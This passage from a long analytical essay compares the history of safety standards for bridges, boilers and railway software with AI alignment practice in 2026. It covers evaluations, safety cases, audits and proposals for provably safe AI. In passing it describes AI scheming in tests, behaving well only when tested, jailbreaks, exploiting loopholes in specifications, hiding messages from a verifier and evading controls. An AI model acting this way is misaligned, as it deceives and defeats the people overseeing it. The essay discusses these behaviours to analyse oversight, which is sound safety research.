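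Bridges are Shaw's main example. Roman builders worked by craft, and builders in the Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution added longer spans and rules of thumb. Shaw dates good theories of forces and materials to 1700, tables of material properties to 1750 and the formal analysis of a whole bridge to 1850. The first date is too early. Shaw credits the theory of bending to Coulomb and Navier in the early eighteenth century, but Coulomb was born in 1736 and Navier in 1785. The corrected dates fit the model better, because they place much of the theory in the same period as industrial demand for bridges.

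Boilers fit this pattern too. River trade led to thousands of steam engines and frequent boiler explosions, which prompted the government to pay for experiments. Train-control software fits less well, because railway engineers borrowed the science behind SACEM's proofs almost ready-made from computing. Interlocking needed very little science.

The model also leaves out compulsion, even though much of an industry can ignore knowledge that is already mature. Shaw cites an estimate that a software idea takes 15 to 20 years to pass from basic research to popular use. Interlocking spread at least that quickly among the leading British railways, but the others waited until Parliament forced them to adopt it.

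### Five candidate preconditions

Some of what these fields had in common may have been necessary, and some may only have helped. A precondition here is something that must already exist for a trigger to produce a workable standard or method. A shared feature is not strictly necessary if even one workable standard was produced without it. Showing that a feature is necessary is harder, because these are only a handful of fields and all of them eventually changed.

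#### A stable artefact

Experience accumulates more easily when people keep building the same kind of thing. By the end of the 1830s, the western steamboat engine had a standard form, with a row of cylindrical boilers feeding simple high-pressure engines. Builders could then improve one detail at a time, and Congress could write rules that applied to nearly every boat. The safety target in the American bridge code was likewise based on about 200 bridges of familiar types.

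Line 14 is a counterexample, because its software was new and the proof did not depend on the record of earlier programs. But railways had been trying to keep trains apart for over 150 years, and engineers knew well what a dangerous state looked like. DO-178 applies to widely differing programs, but under it their developers are expected to follow similar steps. So the artefact can be new if the task or the way of working is familiar.

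#### A requirement that somebody can write down

The two American steamboat laws are the closest thing here to an experiment. The 1838 Act required inspections but didn't specify what inspectors should look for, and it had no measurable effect. The 1852 Act specified a test and a pressure, and explosions fell. Congress also changed who paid the inspectors and who could work as an engineer, so the drop can't be credited to the written test alone.

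None of the other cases contradicts this precondition. The locking table, the invariant and the wind pressure are all requirements that a second person can check. DO-178 is the closest to an exception, because it sets requirements for the development process rather than for a failure rate. The precondition therefore looks necessary, but the requirement may describe only something that people hope will lead to safety, and it may be wrong, as it was for the Boeing 737 MAX.

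#### A theory that predicts beyond experience

Boiler law came well before a complete theory of boilers. Leveson notes that engineers did not understand how steam forms in a boiler until well after 1850, and they learned how cracks grow in metal much later. The Franklin Institute had ruled out some false theories but had not produced a complete, correct one. The 1852 Act worked anyway, because a pressure test can measure a boiler's strength even when engineers cannot explain it.

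The lack of theory still caused problems. A pressure test, like a proof load on a bridge, applies only to one object on one day, so inspectors had to repeat it every year. It revealed little about a crack that was still growing, and nineteenth-century inspectors could look for cracks almost only by eye. Thomson says that boilers of that century seldom worked above about 10 atmospheres, while modern power stations use around 160. American boiler explosions nevertheless fell almost to zero by about 1970. Better steel, better welding, better methods of finding cracks and a theory of how metal breaks made this possible.

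A field can have a useful standard without a predictive theory, as long as it stays near what it has already tested. Interlocking needed only a complete list of forbidden combinations, whereas formal proof cannot start without a mathematical account of what the program does.

#### Failures that people can see and survive

People learn little from a visible failure, such as a boiler explosion, unless someone competent investigates it. British coroners' juries usually returned a verdict of accidental death, often after hearing witnesses who knew even less about boilers than the jurors did. Marten could not assign a cause to 397 of the 1,046 explosions in his records.

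Visibility also depends on how the deaths are grouped. Boilers killed about 70 people a year in Britain in the 1860s, mostly a few at a time and in different towns, and no compulsory inspection followed. *A Fire Code for Software?* (Jones, 2018), a post to a mailing list on system safety, makes a similar point about software, that 200 deaths a year go unnoticed if the victims are not all hurt at the same time.

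Not every change required an accident. SACEM's engineers used testing and proof to find dangerous faults before anyone was hurt. A field needs some way to discover that its designs are wrong, and accidents are the most damaging way to do so.

We cannot tell from these cases whether failures must be survivable for a field to improve. After every explosion and collapse described here, the industry, the government and the public survived and could try again. A field whose failure ended its chance to learn would not appear in a history of how fields improved. Leveson saw this problem for software that controls very destructive systems, where "even a few accidents may be disastrous".

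#### An enforcer independent of the builder

The inspectors of 1838 depended on fees from the people they inspected, and their certificates meant little. Britain's railway inspectors were independent, but until 1889 companies could ignore their advice about old lines. An enforcer seems to need both independence and the power to refuse. It doesn't have to be part of the state, since RATP, as a customer, had both.

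American aviation is a partial exception, because many of the engineers who approve designs for the FAA work for the manufacturers. But the FAA can still withhold the certificate a manufacturer needs to sell an aircraft.

British factory boilers are the strongest counterexample. They became much safer over thirty years in which no official could order an owner to have one inspected. Anyone who bought a new boiler got better steel and machine riveting, however careless they were. But maintenance still depended on the owner. The chairman of one insurance company told Parliament in 1870 that owners sometimes kept running defective boilers after the company refused to renew their policies, and that some of those boilers later exploded.

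## How AI alignment practice compares

AI alignment practice in late 2026 does not fully meet any of the five preconditions. Developers publish many written requirements, but a second person would struggle to check a model against most of them. Researchers are much better at measuring what a model can do than at predicting what it will do. Some outside evaluators are fairly independent, but they cannot stop a release.

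### A stable artefact

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, mostly train a large network on text and then adjust it to follow instructions. Because these models are similar, researchers can put them through the same tests. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 of them on 228 software tasks.

The abilities of AI models change very quickly, however. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached time horizons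 of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Petroski began to worry about cable-stayed bridges when their spans had grown to about two and a half times the intended maximum. Task lengths and bridge spans aren't directly comparable, but a safety rule based on last year's models may be well outside its range of validity this year.

Individual products change too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an auditor's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep adjusting the model and the software around it.

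Existing standards don't fit general-purpose AI models well. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) says that most standards for managing AI risk predate these models and assume a system with a narrow job. Under such standards, a company usually starts by stating what the system is for and where people will use it, which the developer of a general-purpose model can't do completely.

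Unlike the software on line 14 of the Paris metro, frontier models have no single familiar task. But their developers follow similar steps, as developers working under DO-178 do, so a standard for those steps currently looks more feasible than one for the finished model.

### A requirement that somebody can write down

AI developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

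The Spec also has a chain of command for conflicting instructions. OpenAI sets the outer limits, companies that build products on the model direct it within those limits, and users direct it within the limits set by both. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI added guidance on inferring from context what people want and dropped much of the detailed guidance on style.

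Nobody can check harm minimisation the way they could check the microwave oven's heater rule, and none of the five values comes with an acceptable error rate. Examples could make the values more precise, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what a model should do in hard cases.

凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, also says that OpenAI acknowledged its models do not yet fully meet the Spec and was exploring new training methods. The Spec is therefore a target, whereas an aircraft manufacturer whose software missed a requirement would have to fix the software, or justify the gap to the regulator, before the aircraft could carry passengers.

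#### Achiam and Byrnes

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued for something much closer to an engineering specification. In 2021 he tweeted that people worried about existential risk from AI were making a very foolish mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. In 2022 he imagined "hundreds of pages of documentation" listing specific behaviours and "acceptable error tolerances" for each area where people used AI.

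Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes quotes both tweets in his reply, *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He used to work at an engineering firm that built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a probe that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. The engineers knew exactly what each part had to do. For example, a sensor might have to report a measurement every few milliseconds, with noise and drift below stated limits, within a specified range of conditions. The engineers had models that predicted the whole device's performance from its components' tolerances. They designed tests to produce large amounts of data, so that any mismatch with the models would reveal something they had left out.

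Byrnes thinks nobody could write such a specification for an AI that does novel work by itself. He imagines one that founds and runs a company, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because Bezos and his employees had not yet invented it. Such an AI would be valuable because it did things its owners could not have described in advance.

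One reply is to specify only what the AI must never do. A commenter on Byrnes's post recommends methods developed by Nancy Leveson, in which engineers list the unwanted outcomes and then the system states that could lead to them. If lightning must never strike a device, for example, they design the system so that the device is never outside during a thunderstorm. A railway locking table likewise forbids dangerous combinations without specifying where any train should go.

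Byrnes answers that a clever AI that obeys only the letter of the prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. An AI that obeys their spirit needs only one entry, "Don't do bad things", so the other 300 pages add nothing. Nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys even that one entry.

His argument works if the AI itself has to interpret the list. But a locking frame works whether or not the signalman agrees with the table, and developers can similarly enforce some limits on an AI from outside, for example by giving it no means of making payments. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such guards, which are similar to the monitors Rushby suggested for aircraft. They complain that AI companies rely instead on adjusting the model, which they compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

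But a guard can block only what it can detect, and a fraudulent contract is harder to detect than a payment. An AI that runs a company would also need to make payments and sign contracts, so its owners would have to remove many of the guards. Prohibitions are therefore most useful for AI with a restricted job, whereas Byrnes is mainly concerned with AI without such restrictions.

Another commenter would start with narrower tasks, such as making a language model resist certain kinds of attack 99.99 per cent of the time. By the formula used for avionics, if the model resisted about 46,000 test attacks without a failure, testers could be 99 per cent confident that it had reached that rate, provided the attacks were typical of those it would face in use.

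Byrnes doubts that they would be. He compares the proposal to designing a car to run at under 10 kilometres an hour on a warm, dry indoor track. The car might be 99.99 per cent reliable there but useless at high speed in cold rain. He accepts that developers can make language models reliable in familiar situations, but says that after years of work nobody has made one that attackers can't jailbreak (manipulate into ignoring its safety training).

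A third commenter suggests redundancy. A developer would run a data centre of AIs, and if 99.9 per cent of them behaved well, engineers could use what they know about building reliable systems from unreliable parts. But this requires the parts to fail independently. Even separately written programs did not fail independently, and copies of one model have much more in common than those programs did.

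Despite his objections to Achiam, Byrnes thinks alignment will need the rigour of high-reliability engineering, because there may be no second attempt. He expects the specification to describe an AI's motives or disposition instead of its individual actions, and says he doesn't know how anyone would write or test such a specification. OpenAI's revised Spec goes partly in that direction by relying more on values, which apply to more situations than detailed rules do but are harder to check.

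### A theory that predicts beyond experience

Alignment researchers have no equivalent of the flutter calculation for bridges, so they cannot calculate how a network will behave in a new situation. Interpretability researchers are trying to work out what the numbers inside a network do, and their work might eventually make such a calculation possible. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) mentions a proposal to use interpretability findings in safety cases as a qualitative understanding of a model. Engineers could use that understanding to look for particular dangers, but not to calculate a failure rate.

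For now, researchers rely mainly on behavioural tests, called evaluations. The best-developed ones measure capability, and even these show how fast capability is growing more reliably than how capable a given model is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. The reanalysis allowed for uncertainty in those human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times contained a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A safety rule that applied to models above a certain horizon would depend on these less certain numbers.

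Doublings of the time horizon also do not all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Test results may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Differences in measurement may explain some of the gap. But OpenAI has also said its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks,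 according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

Part of the explanation may be how developers train models. They let a model attempt a problem many times and reward it for success. This works best in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. Much alignment research has no such check, so METR also tests tasks that require judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

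In another test, models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. It also reports that recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Apparently a design can come close to METR's minimum standard without being one METR would want to use. Matt Putz, who worked on the tests, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

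A capability test also can't show whether a model is aligned, since a model that can do something harmful may never do it. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and stated that it was not assessing the model's alignment.

Other researchers do test how models tend to behave. Feakins and colleagues cite tests by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The rate of scheming in those tests fell from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent with a new form of training. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, a model that handled a million comparable tasks a day would scheme in 10,000 of them. The tests also do not show whether the rate would be the same in ordinary use.

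### Failures that people can see and survive

AI systems often fail in public. Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. The serious incidents involving general-purpose models fell into four groups:

- deliberate misuse, such as fraud or cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, such as permanently deleting somebody's files;
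- failures of information security;
- social and psychological effects, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Other failures are much harder to see. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that helped allocate care to high-risk patients in the United States. It used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Because less was spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had been concerned about bias but did not notice that their choice of measure introduced it. A patient who missed out on care could not have detected the bias, because seeing it required comparing many patients.

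Organisations may fail to act even when some of their people know about a risk. Kroll and colleagues draw on studies of disasters where this happened, such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. They see similar conditions in the technology industry, including constant rush, weak internal controls, cultures that discourage people from reporting bad news, and safety procedures that staff carry out as ends in themselves.

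Boeing argued to regulators that the successful use of the MCAS software on a military tanker was enough evidence for using it on the 737 MAX. But the two versions differed in important ways, so the tanker's record was not valid evidence for the airliner. Boeing also did not tell pilots about the differences.

Kroll and colleagues think AI safety research concentrates too much on the model. Alignment training, benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) all concern one component, whereas accidents arise from the way components, people and companies interact. They extend this criticism to existential risk, rejecting the very idea of risk "from AI" and arguing that it draws attention away from systems in use.

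Alignment researchers can accept much of what Kroll and colleagues say about organisations. Byrnes writes that AI companies lack the capability, culture and time for high-reliability engineering, and that most do not want to do it. But he also argues that advanced AI will differ from other components because it will look for ways around its controls. Kroll and colleagues call it a mistake to treat AI as too new for traditional ideas of safety to work. Yet in the method they recommend, engineers ask how a system could reach a harmful state. One possible way is for a model to get around its controls, so their method gives no reason to leave that possibility out.

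### An enforcer independent of the builder

#### Safety cases

An enforcer needs something to examine before it can approve or refuse a system. In several British industries this is a safety case, which the nuclear industry formally adopted in 1965. AI researchers began to adapt the idea in 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute has a research programme on them.

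In a typical early AI safety case, the developer argues that a finished model is safe to release because tests show it can't do something dangerous, such as help with a serious cyberattack. Feakins and colleagues argue that this uses the name "safety case" but leaves out most of the method. An aircraft engine is safe because its engineers worked to reduce hazards at every stage of its development. Tests are only one part of the evidence for an engine's safety, but they are the main evidence in many AI safety cases, where the argument starts after the model is finished.

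Feakins and colleagues illustrate the alternative with the danger that a model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer starts with the source of the hazard, which is relevant material in the training data. There is too much data to remove all such material, so the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect, so the developer adds a second kind of training. Finally, the developer records the remaining risk, and a named person or body decides whether to accept it.

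They also object to how AI researchers choose hazards. One influential framework considers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. But a badly specified goal might cause trivial harm in one product and a disaster in another. Safety engineers would record the goal as a hazard in both.

These criticisms are fair, but even a safety case that covered the model's whole life would show that the developer had trained the model to refuse, but not how much this had reduced the danger. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from other industries may not work for frontier AI, and that the field has few established standards from which to derive requirements.

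They also note that a safety engineer normally combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and that the severity of human extinction seems infinite. They suggest using the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they were worth. But if the possible harm is infinite, it is hard to see how any precaution could cost too much.

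Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, objects for a different reason. He thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. They share his worry about documents that merely confirm a decision already made, which safety engineers call "paper safety".

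#### Outside auditors

Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessment in December 2025 was voluntary, and that companies usually arranged it through confidential contracts. Most evaluators could only question a model and read its answers, as an ordinary user can. They assessed one version of a model at one point in time, and depended on the company's goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

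Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first matched best practice when they wrote. At the second, auditors would see more confidential information and examine the company as well as its models. At the fourth, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

METR's 2026 test of Claude Opus 5.5 gives an idea of how far auditing has developed. METR worked unpaid and had access to the model for ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

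METR had much deeper access for a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

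METR also examined part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models.

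METR was independent enough to disagree in public, but Anthropic had written the threshold and decided when it had been met. METR cannot delay the release of a new model, so it has even less power than Britain's pre-1889 railway inspectors, who could at least delay the opening of a new line.

#### Laws and standards

Governments can supply the missing power, but they have used it cautiously. Brundage and colleagues compared their own four groups of risk with two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI:

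| Risk | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Partly covered | Fully covered |
| Unintended behaviour | Partly covered | Fully covered |
| Information security | Fully covered | Fully covered |
| Social and psychological effects | Not covered | Partly covered |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to get the state's approval to release a model. The EU code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show compliance with the AI Act until European standards bodies publish a harmonised standard. Meeting that standard would give a company a legal presumption of compliance.

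The Act itself is binding. It allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a developer that refuses. Of all these rules, the Act comes closest to granting the power of an aviation regulator, though an aviation regulator decides whether to approve an aircraft before it carries passengers.

AI companies also set safety levels, which require stronger precautions as models become more capable. Feakins and colleagues compare these with the safety integrity levels used for railway software. But an industry standard defines the railway levels, while each company defines its own and can change them.

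Insurers and large buyers could push AI developers toward audits without a new law. Brundage and colleagues mention a proposed underwriting standard that would offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models. They also recommend that governments use their power as buyers, as RATP did, and require audits of the frontier AI they buy, especially for health and defence.

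## Proposals to prove AI systems safe

Tests cannot show that an AI will always behave well, so some researchers want the developers of dangerous AI systems to supply something closer to the proofs that RATP demanded for the Paris metro. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out this idea most fully in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They point out that users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had gone through months of evaluation. They also worry that an AI could recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

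### A world model, a specification and a verifier

By their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which depends on three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and what the designers don't know about them;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

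The AI itself can remain a black box, because the verifier can check what it proposes to do.

Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a town's water tank, and tries to pump when electricity is cheap. Once a minute it chooses a speed, which can raise the water by anything from 0 to 10 centimetres a minute. In the world model, the town uses between 2 and 6 centimetres a minute, and a sensor reads the level to within 5 centimetres. The specification requires the level to stay between 100 and 900 centimetres. Before each change of speed, the verifier works out the worst that could happen:

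| Sensor reading | Speed the AI proposes | Worst case a minute later | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 880 | 8 | 880 + 5 + 8 − 2 = 891 | Allow |
| 892 | 8 | 892 + 5 + 8 − 2 = 903 | Refuse |
| 108 | 0 | 108 − 5 + 0 − 6 = 97 | Refuse |

When the verifier rejects the AI's proposal, a simple backup controller takes over. It switches the pump off if the sensor reads above 500 and runs it at full speed otherwise. The designers can prove that the backup keeps the water within the limits, because the level always falls when the pump is off and rises when it runs at full speed. So if the level starts within the limits, it stays there indefinitely, whatever the AI proposes.

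This guarantee already allows for uncertainty about the town's demand and the sensor's error. The world model gives a range for each but no probabilities, and the proof holds for every value in both ranges.

The world model may also be wrong. For example, a burst main could drain the tank much faster than 6 centimetres a minute. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for this. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε (epsilon) at each step, the system stays safe for n steps with a probability of at least:

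(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in ten million per minute, the probability that the tank stays safe is about 99.99 per cent over a day but only about 95 per cent over a year. This is one reason for the proposal to approve a system for a limited period and then check it again.

Someone also has to estimate ε. By the formula used for failure-free runs of avionics software, a water company would need about 87 years of records with no departure from the model to be 99 per cent confident that ε is no more than one in ten million. Records from a hundred similar tanks could provide the same evidence in less than a year, but only if the same things go wrong at all of them.

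Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching for such departures while the system runs. If the level drops 30 centimetres in a minute, the model is clearly wrong, and a monitor can switch to a backup that depends on weaker assumptions.

They also grade each part by how much safety it would provide. Rules written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI, such as those in OpenAI's Model Spec, reach level 2 on a specification scale from 0 to 7. A standard set of tests reaches level 2 on a verifier scale from 0 to 10, and the authors think strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

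### Code, neural networks and the physical world

A proof about the pump could cover the verifier's code, the neural network that chooses the speed, or the water in the tank. Engineers have made the most progress with proofs about code. In HACMS, a project run by the American defence research agency DARPA, they built software components with proofs and put them into real vehicles, including a piloted helicopter. The components withstood professional attackers' attempts to break in. One component was seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof took roughly 20 person-years.

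AI agents can now write code much faster than people can prove it correct. For example, the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program for biologists, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Agents have also written proofs tens of millions of lines long, though the largest are in mathematics.

Proving properties of a neural network is harder. A typical network multiplies and adds numbers in layers, and between layers it replaces negative totals with zero. A verification tool can follow ranges of values through these steps. If one unit computes 2x − y, and x and y each lie between 0 and 1, its total lies between −1 and 2, so its output lies between 0 and 2. After several layers the ranges often become too wide to prove anything. The tool then has to split the problem into cases, and the number of cases can grow exponentially.

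In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues applied a more exact method to 45 small networks designed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network had 300 units and about 13,000 learned numbers. The team proved that nearly all the networks would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close, straight ahead and approaching. Tools have improved since then, but even a small language model has a few billion learned numbers, over 100,000 times as many. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, calls such models "completely intractable to reason about" in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds adds that proofs often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, in which case the conclusions don't apply to the network that actually runs.

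Researchers have two ways around this. One is to replace the network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a small network that had learned to add. An automated tool turned it into an ordinary Python program, and researchers proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example.

The other way is to prove that a machine stays safe under the network's control without analysing every number inside the network. Researchers look for a formula that scores each state of the machine, like a height on the side of a bowl. If every step lowers the score, the machine must settle towards the bottom. An AI can search for the formula, and a much simpler program can check it.

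A formal proof about a physical system applies only to a model of that system. Andrew Dickson illustrates this with the Perseverance rover in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. Engineers used PropCheck to show that the rover's landing software would not fail because of bugs. The proof did not cover the physical landing on Mars or the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect code would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

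### ARIA's change of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed these ideas with £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to develop mathematical languages and tools, train AI systems to use them, and apply the results to physical systems that AI could help to run. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper", a verifier that must approve what the AI does.

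In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main competition for funds to train specialised AI, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the previous four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he had expected, so he thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win.

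In the programme's second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, the new director and a co-author of the 2024 proposal, adds a political reason. She writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. The programme moved £18 million from training AI to building tools for large teams of AI agents. One planned tool is a database that can refuse to store a theorem unless a valid proof comes with it.

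The programme now starts with cybersecurity. In 2025, Dalrymple's favourite candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Parts of these systems used to communicate over dedicated wires but now use the internet, where attackers can reach them.

ARIA has therefore moved from proving what an AI's actions will do towards proving code, which is much more achievable. A proved firewall could help protect a water company from attackers, including hostile AI, but it would not show whether the AI running the company's pumps was aligned. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to physical systems later, but the programme is due to end in 2027.

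### Modelling people and biology

Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that a machine that makes DNA could come with a proof that it will not produce certain dangerous sequences. Dickson replied that predicting what a new virus does to a person would take a simulation of the whole body over several years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single, unusually simple cell.

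Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model doesn't have to be precise if it errs on the safe side. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, a verifier could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body.

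The pump's world model errs on the safe side in the same way, but it can't go too far. If the model allowed the town to use up to 50 centimetres a minute, the designers could not prove that even the backup controller was safe, because the pump supplies at most 10. A useful model has to include everything that could really happen, but not much more. Ammann's virus model may also leave out real dangers, since cell entry is only one way for DNA to do harm. Dickson mentions another, inserting a harmful sequence directly into human cells.

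People are harder to model than viruses. Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving the verifier a set of actions each person might take and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. This could work for pedestrians near a self-driving car, because people can only run so fast. But someone reading a chatbot's answer might do almost anything next, so the verifier would have to block nearly every answer. Ammann agrees that natural language is too open for this approach and does not recommend it for chatbots.

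Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that if AI can become dangerous enough to escape human control, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because in many such scenarios the AI reliably carries out complicated plans. The conclusion doesn't follow as directly as it seems. The AI's model of the world might exist only as numbers in its network, where nobody could check it. The AI would also have less to predict, since it needs to know the results of just one plan, while the verifier's model has to cover everything the AI might propose.

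### Incomplete specifications

The pump's specification mentions only the water level, so an AI could meet it while switching the pump on and off every minute until the motor burned out. An engineer would probably avoid that without being told, but an AI searching for the cheapest electricity might not. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a measure which usually tracks harm may stop tracking it once an AI is trying to satisfy the measure. A specification for a strong planner therefore has to be very accurate.

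Ammann replies that designers don't have to write down everything people value. They can list the states that one system must not enter, and use other AI tools to search for gaps in the list. Outsiders can also read an explicit specification and object to it. These are advantages over rules that an AI interprets for itself, but they don't ensure that anyone will notice what is missing. Boeing's engineers had written requirements for MCAS and still didn't catch the dangerous one.

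An AI could also hide a message in a solution that meets the specification, for instance in a pattern of pump speeds. Ammann suggests requiring a second proof that no other solution is correct. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. Most practical problems have many acceptable solutions, so designers would usually have to settle for narrowing the AI's choice among them.

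### Scale and scope

Some computer scientists have argued that proving a superintelligent AI safe is impossible in principle, because no method can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk answer this in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict, and engineers regularly prove properties of much more complicated programs. A verifier doesn't need to decide every case, since it can reject any program it cannot prove safe.

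The practical objection is stronger. Hatfield-Dodds says the 2024 proposal only replaces one problem with another, because its supporters still have to show that the world model matches the world. Ammann agrees that large networks are too big to prove anything useful about, but says that guaranteed safe AI was meant to prove claims about a proposed action's effects in the world model, not about the network.

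Ammann also argues that a proof can be useful even if it covers only a short time. The pump's verifier checks only the next minute, which is enough because the backup can safely take over at whatever level the AI leaves the water.

Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 proposal was drafted and was offered co-authorship, does not believe its core claims. In a reply to Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds calls the approach "vaporware," asks for a demonstration, and complains that supporters talk about simple, well-understood settings when they discuss feasibility but about powerful AI when they explain why the work matters.

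Ammann recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and research management, and argues that many narrow applications could add up to something broad. That is a reasonable case for funding the work, but it partly supports Hatfield-Dodds's point, because the list leaves out chatbots, one of the main uses of the frontier models that alignment researchers worry about.

Even a valid proof might not apply to the machine in use. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the DNA machine on the bench, with all its wires and transistors, is the one described in the proof. The problem is worse for an AI that people use over the internet. Ammann suggests cryptographic signatures and hardware that reveals tampering, but the 2026 thesis still lists the problem among the open challenges.

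### What cheaper proofs change

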